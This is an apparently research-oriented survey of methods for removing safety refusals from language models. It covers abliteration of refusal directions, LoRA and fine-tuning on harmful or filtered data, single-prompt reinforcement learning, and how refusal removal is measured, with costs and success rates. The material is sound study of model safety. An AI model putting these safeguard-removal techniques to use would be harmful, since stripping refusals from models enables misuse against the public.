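Two perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other often became weaker in later layers, because those layers use the output of earlier ones. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several that suppressed refusals, though those found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together removed more refusals, and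 removing four or more worked better than removing the single difference of averages. Removing several differences of averages, taken from different layers, did not produce a similar gain.

This is good evidence that refusal in that model has more than one mechanism, but the gradient search might have found directions that no prompt ever activates. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues trained nonsense suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and got past refusals 36% of the time. Prompts can therefore affect this direction, at least when they include suffixes trained to do so.

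### Why several directions need not all be removed

Wollschläger and colleagues built their cones from directions that each suppress refusals when removed alone. A cone therefore gives the person editing the model more directions to choose from, and the edit does not necessarily have to remove all of them.

If a refusal depends on several signals together, removing any one of them prevents it, but if each signal can cause a refusal independently, an edit has to deal with all of them. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the directions, because a map of them doesn't show how the signals combine.

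Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran such a test with eleven kinds of refusal. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

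Adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of the responses. One made the model stress that it was not human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues then removed one direction at a time and counted how many requests the model stopped refusing. The table shows four of their twelve directions.

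| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| A mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction taken from one kind of prompt usually transferred poorly to other kinds, but a single direction taken from a mixture of prompts removed most refusals in all three models. The low figures for the safety direction are puzzling, because Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals. The result for the mixed direction is more informative, because it is still only one direction.

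Geometry partly explains why removing a single average direction works. If eleven directions of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of 0.74 with each. Removing the average direction from each one shortens it by about a third. What remains may be too weak to make the reply begin with a refusal.

Joad and colleagues found further signs of a shared core by using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break the residual stream into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The different kinds of refusal shared a small group of features, and each kind also had features of its own that mostly affected wording or subject.

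Removing several directions may still help with the refusals that remain after a single edit. Young notes that Piras and colleagues reported better results from removing several directions than from removing one. Any improvement would need to be checked on each model.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model represents a request's harmfulness in one direction and the decision to refuse it in another. They took the harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages.

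Adding the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, also reports that a model may refuse a request it internally judges harmless.

Later work supports the separation but differs on which layers show it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and diverge most in the late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual mixture-of-experts model in which they differ throughout. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10, and its size grew from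 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The studies used different models, and *HARC* compares two average directions, whereas *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compares the harm direction with the actual change when the model refused.

The connection between the two signals may also vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found refusals linked to a harm signal in two of the four models it tested, with causal evidence only for OLMo. In a third model, refusals followed broader moral content, and the fourth was unclear. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's, so these models do use the harm signal.

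Abliteration probably affects both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal to some degree. The standard direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, which differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. But it is taken from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues located refusal, and from the layer where it controls refusal best. An edited model may therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. That would fit earlier work, cited by Arditi and colleagues, in which nonsense suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely intact. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues tested did suppress the refusal direction.

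### Where the edit breaks

The proof that an edited matrix cannot write along $\hat r$ assumes that its output goes straight into the residual stream. In Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, it first passes through a normalisation step. This divides the output $u$ by its typical size and multiplies each number by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{u_i}{\mathrm{rms}(u)},\qquad \mathrm{rms}(u)=\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_j u_j^2}$$

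In the two-number example, the edited matrix produced (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat r$. If the gains are 1 and 2, normalisation turns this into about (1.13, −1.70), whose component along $\hat r$ is −0.68. Without the edit, that component would have been 2.2. The edit still changes the signal, but it would remove it completely only if all the gains were equal.

Young points out that this makes direction-based edits incomplete on four of the eight larger models in the comparison. Young also tested a version that accounts for the gains. A newer model with this step may keep more of its refusals than an older one without it, even if its safety training is no better. Qwen3.8-27B does not have this step.

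Automated tools also differ from the full edit by design. In Young's tests, Heretic's direction-based methods changed only the attention and feed-forward output matrices, with a strength that varied between layers, and left the token table unchanged. Some of the refusal direction can therefore remain in the residual stream, even in models without output normalisation.

Later layers can also compensate for the edit. When researchers disable one part of a language model, other parts sometimes take over its work, an effect known as self-repair. Joad and colleagues mention a study that found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. If the edit covers only some layers, the unedited ones can write along $\hat r$ again. A complete edit prevents this, so later layers would have to bring the refusal back along a different direction. Young suggests self-repair as a possible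 reason why some models resist the edit, but did not measure it.

The estimate of $\hat r$ can also be wrong because the difference between the two averages includes everything that separates the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are mostly short commands about crime and the harmless ones are long questions about cooking, $\hat r$ mixes refusal with length, style and subject. Removing it may damage unrelated behaviour and leave some of the refusal signal behind.

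Young cites work by Petrov in which matching the prompts by subject produced no usable refusal direction, perhaps because closely matched prompts also share much of the signal that leads to a refusal. It also matters where the direction is measured. In another study Young cites, a direction computed from a layer's own output controlled refusal, but one of the same strength computed from the running sum in the residual stream did not.

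Even a clean set of prompts gives a useful direction only if the two groups are far enough apart. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure this by comparing the gap between the groups with the spread inside them:

$$d=\frac{(\text{difference between the two averages})^2}{\text{sum of the two variances}}$$

Each average here is the mean of the prompts' components along $\hat r$. In the two-number example, the averages are 5 apart. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, $d$ is 12.5 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 5, $d$ falls to 0.5, and many harmless prompts have a larger component along $\hat r$ than many harmful ones. The removed direction then has little to do with what makes the model refuse. A difference of averages also doesn't capture the shape of each group, so some newer methods match both the average and the spread of the harmful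 activations to those of the harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues take the opposite approach and train models so that the two groups overlap but the models still refuse.

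## How fine-tuning removes refusals

Abliteration calculates a change to the weights from a few hundred prompts, whereas fine-tuning continues to train a finished chat model on replies that comply, so that it gradually refuses less. In 2023, researchers showed that ten examples could be enough. Fine-tuning can also add new knowledge to a model, which abliteration cannot.

### Why so little training is enough

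Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make each token of a desired reply $y$ more probable, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it, by minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Developers use this same loss to teach refusals. If the replies in the new data comply, it pushes the model the other way.

Fine-tuning on compliant replies produces the largest gradients at the start of the reply. Suppose a chat model gives a compliant first word such as "Sure" a probability of 0.1% and a typical later token 90%. The loss is 6.9 for the first word and 0.1 for the later token. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is about ten times as large for the first word.

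The first few words of a reply strongly affect whether a model refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began the base model's replies with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they began the chat models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

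Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models and found that the token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a reply and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment. Ordinary safety training does little to change later tokens because people rarely write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then breaks off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that training would penalise.

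Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first tokens of the answers had the largest losses and gradients, and their probabilities changed most.

Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference optimisation. Summed over the first 128 tokens, it suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly as the standard form, and the difference persisted well beyond the opening of the reply.

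The rest of a harmful answer draws on what the model learned in pretraining, and safety training mostly leaves that in place. Young cites a study in which preference optimisation taught a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but did not remove that ability. The model's recognition of harm also survives. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat template's assistant-turn marker partway through replies. The longer the reply was by that point, the more clearly the model's internal state at the marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones.

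### How LoRA makes training affordable

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than inference, because the program also stores a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) puts the requirement at more than 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model. At the same ratio, Qwen3.8-27B would need more than 330 GB.

LoRA freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

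$$h=Wx+BAx$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. A feed-forward matrix of 5,120 by 17,408 in Qwen3.8-27B has 89 million weights. If the product $BA$ has rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have about 180,000, or 0.2% as many. Only the weights in $A$ and $B$ need gradients and running averages. The frozen weights can also be quantised to 4.5 bits each, which reduces their size to about 15.6 GB. Training produces a small file called an adapter, which people can share on its own and add to their copy of the original model.

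### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested an open-weight model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the highest harmfulness score, before and after fine-tuning.

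| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none of them harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another general set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The results for the Alpaca and Dolly datasets matter more to ordinary users, who may weaken a model's refusals by training on such data without meaning to. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. After fine-tuning, the models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than other kinds of harmful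 request.

Some apparently harmless data sets contain a few harmful examples, but these explain only part of the loss of safety. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that removing the unsafe examples from the training data of LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, and retraining it only partly restored its safety. Versions trained with LoRA had also become less safe than fully fine-tuned ones, although LoRA changes far fewer parameters. Without the unsafe examples, the two performed about equally, so the LoRA versions had probably learned more from those examples.

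Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that larger models were no harder to change. They fine-tuned the model on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). The model's MMLU score went from 62% to 63%. Most refusals of copyright requests disappeared too, although the training data contained no such requests. This is probably because refusals on different subjects share opening words such as "I cannot", so a model that learns not to start its replies that way does so on every subject.

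By 2024, costs had fallen further. Volkov removed most refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50 and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50, using about 5,000 to 18,000 question-answer pairs. The adapters were less than 100 MB. Scores on multiple-choice tests barely fell. However, Volkov's measure of harmful replies counted attempts to answer, so it would also have included useless answers.

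### Training on conversations without refusals

Many people make uncensored models without using harmful data. In 2023, hobbyists often started with a base model and a public collection of instructions and answers. Many of the answers came from ChatGPT and included its refusals and moral lectures. The hobbyists searched for stock phrases typical of these, deleted the conversations that contained them and trained the base model on the rest, so it learned to hold a conversation from examples without refusals.

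Searching for phrases misses refusals in unusual wording, and some base models already refuse some harmful requests. The method also has less effect on a finished chat model, because filtered conversations contain few harmful requests and so do little to replace the refusals the model has already learned. The Alpaca result suggests the likely size of the effect. Llama 2 7B Chat became noticeably less safe but still avoided the most harmful answers to more than 80% of the requests.

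In Lin and colleagues' 2025 count, models made by training or fine-tuning outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one. Heretic has probably narrowed that gap since.

### R1 1776 and political censorship

Fine-tuning can also target one kind of refusal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, avoided subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* points out that this avoidance could affect ordinary business questions, such as what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. The American search company Perplexity released a retrained version, R1 1776, with open weights.

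According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to find text about them in several languages. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, wrote a factual answer with step-by-step reasoning for each, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. Deleting refusals from existing data would not have been enough, because R1 often answered with official messaging instead of refusing. Abliteration has the same limitation because it can make a model answer but does not correct the answer. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, and that Perplexity did not disclose its sources.

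In Perplexity's own test of 1,000 prompts, the original model censored about 85% of its answers and R1 1776 censored none. Human annotators and AI judges rated the answers, according to Perplexity's model card. R1 1776 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, down from the original's 81.0%, and its scores on three other benchmarks changed by a few tenths of a point.

A fixed set of prompts can miss subjects that nobody thought to include. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead had models list their own forbidden subjects, by writing the start of the list for them, and then checked whether they refused requests about each one. On a model with published safety data, the method found 31 of 36 refused topics. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 appeared largely uncensored at full precision, but an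 8-bit copy again gave refusals in line with Chinese government positions. Kadadekar found that 8-bit copies refused about as often as the originals overall, but an average can hide changes on a few subjects. If the model was already close to refusing on those subjects, rounding errors could have been enough to make it refuse again.

### Reinforcement learning from a single prompt

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply answers for it to learn from. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same prompt and another AI model scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the replies that scored above the group's average. If three replies score 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5, so only the third becomes more likely. Microsoft (2026) notes that developers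 commonly use GRPO to make models better behaved, and that changing what it rewards can have the opposite effect.

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, fine-tuned models by rewarding replies that complied with harmful requests and penalising large departures from the original model, to protect its other abilities. In tests on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, training on a single, fairly mild prompt was enough to remove refusals. Afterwards, gpt-oss-20b complied with 93% of requests on SORRY-Bench, up from 13%, across all 44 categories of harm, although the prompt belonged to only one.

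Russinovich and colleagues compared the methods by multiplying the rate of harmful answers by the share of ordinary benchmark performance that the model kept. Averaged over the models tested, training on many prompts scored 81%, training on one prompt 79% and abliteration 69%. That gap probably overstates the advantage of training, because they tuned their own method for each model family but took the abliterated models from public uploads, whose quality varies. For gpt-oss-20b, the abliterated copy gave more harmful answers than the one-prompt version on three of the five safety benchmarks and fewer on the other two. The score for following instructions fell from 69% to 59% in the one-prompt version and to 66% in the abliterated copy.

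Shallow alignment explains why refusals give way so quickly, but this training changed more than the opening words. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. After training on the single prompt, its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. The training had changed how harmful the model judged requests to be, or at least how harmful it said they were.

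Russinovich and colleagues also applied the method to an image generator, a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion, using only sexual prompts. The share of harmful images generated from such prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that a language model already has the relevant knowledge and only needs to stop refusing, while an image model may still have to learn some of the concepts.

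### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker had expert staff, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA stayed roughly the same.

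They then tried to add skills by training one copy of gpt-oss-120b on biology with a web browser and another on computer security exercises. The biology model improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and did about as well as o3 on a set run with the outside organisation SecureBio. The security training made little difference. The original model had never refused these exercises, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. On simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints.

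OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained models did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it also had better training tools than most attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that they did not try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. They also did not retrain the rival open models they used for comparison, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The conclusion applies to the models of mid-2025, and open-weight models have become much more capable since.

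OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced this way, and the two models did about equally well on biology. This weakens the case for OpenAI's filtering, which at this strength apparently left no measurable gap in what gpt-oss could do.

### Fine-tuning and abliteration compared

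| | Abliteration | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A few hundred prompts, no answers | Ten to many thousands of prompts with answers | As little as one prompt, plus a model to score replies |
| Compute | Under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model | Under $2.50 for a model of that size with LoRA | More per example, since the model writes many replies |
| Typical side effects | Damage to whatever else uses the removed direction | Forgetting, and imitation of the training data's style and errors | Drift towards whatever the scoring model rewards |
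| New knowledge or skills | None | Yes, if the data contain them | Can strengthen skills the model can already practise |

The methods no longer differ much in cost, at least for models of this size, but they differ more in the data they need. Abliteration needs no harmful answers, and programs such as Heretic automate it, so it is the easier choice for someone who only wants fewer refusals. Fine-tuning changes whichever weights affect the loss and does not depend on finding a refusal direction, so it may still work where refusal is spread over several directions or where normalisation weakens abliteration's edit. It also requires more judgement about training data, because poor data produce a poor model.

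The last row of the table matters most for misuse. Young cites a study in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 46% to 50%. Fine-tuning can increase both compliance and skill, though the gpt-oss results suggest that large gains in skill are much harder to get than compliance.

### How later training can bring refusals back

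People sometimes train an abliterated model further, to repair damage or teach it a new style, and the refusals may return. The edit leaves a matrix $W'$ that cannot write along the refusal direction, so $\hat r^{\top}W'=0$. If training then changes the matrix by $\Delta W$,

$$\hat r^{\top}(W'+\Delta W)=\hat r^{\top}\Delta W$$

and nothing in ordinary training keeps this at zero. If the new data contain refusals, the loss rewards any change that makes them more probable, whether along the old direction or a new one. An abliterated model probably still represents harmful requests as harmful, so it only has to learn to refuse in response to that signal again.

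The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from non-abliterated models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that a LoRA adapter trained only on harmful requests and refusals cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks to near zero, with little effect on other abilities. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applies the same kind of training to reasoning models, which can lose some reasoning ability when developers retrain all their weights for safety.

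A small number of refusals in a mixed data set can also have a large effect. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, which produced a harmful answer rate of 91.8%. Adding ten safety examples to the training data lowered the rate to 72.1%, and adding fifty lowered it to 26.4%. Public collections of chatbot conversations often contain refusals, so someone who retrains an uncensored model on ordinary chat data may unintentionally restore some of its refusals.

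## How removal is measured and what it costs the model

Researchers need to know how often an edited model refuses, whether its answers are useful, and what else the edit changed. A refusal count alone is not enough, because a model that refuses 3 of 100 harmful prompts may answer the other 97 competently or write nonsense. All the common measures produce errors, and some findings reverse when researchers switch measures.

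### Counting refusals

The method that takes the least computation is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used such a list with a safety classifier, and Heretic uses one with 33 entries to guide its search. Phrase lists misclassify some answers as refusals and some refusals as answers. "Picking locks is illegal in some places, but here is how it works" contains a warning word, so it may count as a refusal even though it answers the question. "Have you thought about calling a locksmith?" contains no listed phrase, so it counts as an answer.

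*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) checked a phrase list against a classifier trained to recognise refusals, using 900 replies from six abliterated models. The phrase list counted 72.2% of the replies as answers, while the classifier counted 95.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 50% and 100%. Most of the replies on which the two methods disagreed gave a disclaimer and then tried to answer. When Young removed general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the list, the share counted as answers rose to 96.8%, close to the classifier's figure. But the shorter list caught only 11 of the 39 replies that the classifier called refusals, and it flagged as refusals 18 that the classifier counted as answers, so the two kinds of error partly cancelled out.

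In a larger study of November 2026, Young found that phrase lists did not consistently miss refusals. Over 42 edited models, a list applied to the first 100 tokens of each reply gave almost the same average refusal rate as an AI judge, but for a single model the two typically differed by 7 points, in either direction. Applied to whole replies of up to 512 tokens, the list gave a rate 8.4 points higher than the judge's, mainly because warnings often come late in a long answer. Young had expected phrase lists to miss refusals, as an unreviewed report by a Heretic contributor had suggested, with 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts by phrase list and more than 33 by an AI judge.

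Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree on individual replies, after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the list and the judge agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The list and the judge agreed on 92% of whole replies from the ten unedited models, against 70% expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is 0.73. For the 32 edited copies of the larger models, they agreed on 72%, against 53% expected by chance, and $\kappa$ falls to 0.40. Phrase lists are therefore less reliable on edited models, which Heretic uses them to assess.

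AI judges are probably better than phrase lists, but they also make mistakes. Young's main judge was WildGuard, a language model trained to label refusals and harmful replies. In earlier tests that Young cites, agreement with human labels reached a $\kappa$ of 0.37 for phrase lists, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for the best judges. Nobody had compared WildGuard's labels with human labels on replies from edited models. A second judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed well with WildGuard ($\kappa$ = 0.82), but two judges can share the same errors. The two OLMo models in the study also come from WildGuard's developer, and the training data for both include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's data set.

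### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Some researchers count harmful compliance rather than refusals, meaning replies that carry out a harmful request. Of the replies from Young's larger edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals, a separate classifier classified 75% as harmful. The other quarter neither refused nor gave the harmful content. About two thirds of the non-refusals reached the 512-token limit, so the classifier's label was often based on only the beginning of an answer.

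A reply can also sound harmful and be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes a way to measure this with questions that have known answers. The researchers made Llama 3.1 70B refuse questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse and $A_1$ its accuracy when a jailbreak succeeds, the tax is

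$$\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}$$

A drop from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. Young cites losses of up to 92% from this work. The tax varies with the attack, so that figure is weak evidence about abliteration, but it shows that a model can rarely refuse and still give much worse answers.

### What KL divergence misses

Because Heretic measures KL divergence only on the first token of a reply, an edited model can begin an answer exactly as the original would and go wrong in the fourth line of a calculation. In Young's 2025 tests, Heretic's edit of DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence of eight models, 0.043, and cost 4.5 points on GSM8K. Its edit of Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and cost 0.2 points. (The DeepSeek loss is not far outside the margin of error.)

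The 2026 study has stronger evidence. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence was unrelated to the change in test scores, with a correlation of −0.03. Young also measured the divergence over whole replies. Take a reply $y_1,\dots,y_T$ that the original model wrote to a harmless prompt, and compare the probabilities that the two models give each of its tokens:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{edited}}(y_t)}$$

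This measure had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in scores, so models that had moved further from the original tended to lose more. Its values for the 42 main edited models ranged from 0.004 to 0.279, meaning that an edited model typically gave each token between 0.4% and 24% less probability than the original. Even this measure is only a moderate guide, so there is no good substitute for testing the model's abilities directly.

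### Are newer models harder to edit?

Young tested Weidmann's claim that removing a refusal direction works badly on the newest models. The test used five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same family, and Young edited all ten with Heretic 2.0, running 100 trials per search. For each model, Young considered only trials with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1 and selected the one with the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts, using a list of phrases to detect refusals. Young then used WildGuard to count refusals on 972 held-out harmful prompts.

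The table shows the percentage of those prompts that each model refused, with an arrow from the older model's figure to the newer one's. Both models had undergone the same kind of edit.

| Older → newer model | Unedited | Difference of averages | Norm-preserving | Several directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
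| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim best. The two original models refused about equally often, but norm-preserving removal left a refusal rate of 3.6% in the older model and 65.0% in the newer one, while ARA, Weidmann's own method, worked well on both. In the Gemma pair, ARA worked far better on the newer model. In the larger Qwen pair, it worked far worse on the newer model, although that model's refusal rate was also 13 percentage points higher before any edit. In the Mistral pair, age made little difference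 with any method. A test of only one pair could therefore have led to very different conclusions, depending on the pair chosen.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Heretic's search is partly random. Young repeated the searches on the two small models with a different random seed and estimated a run-to-run standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of $9.2\times\sqrt2\approx 13$ points. Only 5 of the 16 differences between older and newer models in the four larger pairs are more than twice that, and ARA's 26.0-point difference for Gemma is barely so. The repeated runs are about equally consistent with a variation that is smaller for refusal rates near 0% and 100% and larger for those in the middle. If so, only the norm-preserving result for OLMo stands out from the random variation. In the small pair,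 ARA left the newer model with a refusal rate 14.2 points higher than the older model's in the first run, but no higher in the second.

The choice of prompts mattered too. Two hundred of the 972 prompts asked for malicious code and came from a collection Young had compiled. After the three direction-based methods, the refusal rate on those prompts averaged 49 points higher in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 2, but on the public prompts it was 7 points lower. Counting refusals by phrase list on the development prompts also reversed the difference between older and newer models after ARA in three of the four larger pairs.

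Young lists further limits. The larger models had only one search per method, so the estimate of chance variation comes from much smaller models. Each prompt got one reply, with no random sampling and with the models' reasoning turned off. No person checked the labels. Heretic had to refit the ARA edits before saving them, and for four of the saved models, the number of refusals on the 100 development prompts differed by 5 to 9 from the number during the search. Young also added several analyses after seeing the results. The two models in a pair differ in size, architecture and training as well as age, so even a reliable difference between them doesn't show that better safety training caused it.

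The refusal rates also depend on the search budget and the limit on divergence. One public abliterated copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the same prompts, compared with 14.0% for the best of Young's four, and its average test score was within a point of the original's. The figures in the table therefore don't show how much refusal would remain after a more determined effort, but they are better evidence on how to test such edits. Young recommends using at least two kinds of edit, repeated searches, prompts from several sources and two or more judges, with people checking a sample of the replies the judges disagree on.

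### How much ability the edits cost

Most of the 42 edited models in Young's 2026 study lost little performance. Across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, each model's average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. All but one of the models also refused fewer harmless prompts than their originals, which many users would consider an improvement.

The worst damage came from an extra experiment in which Young adjusted the norm-preserving edit to compensate for the normalisation step that weakens it in Gemma and OLMo models. In Gemma 4 31B this lowered the refusal rate by another 20 points, but the average test score fell by 21.4 points. The model lost 53 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but only 10 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage. The first-token divergence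 was still within the limit.

The 2025 comparison covered four tools and sixteen models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Heretic ran on all sixteen. The others, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's abliterator, ran on eleven, nine and five, though Young did not try every combination. Only three models had test scores for the original and for three of the tools. Their GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
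|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

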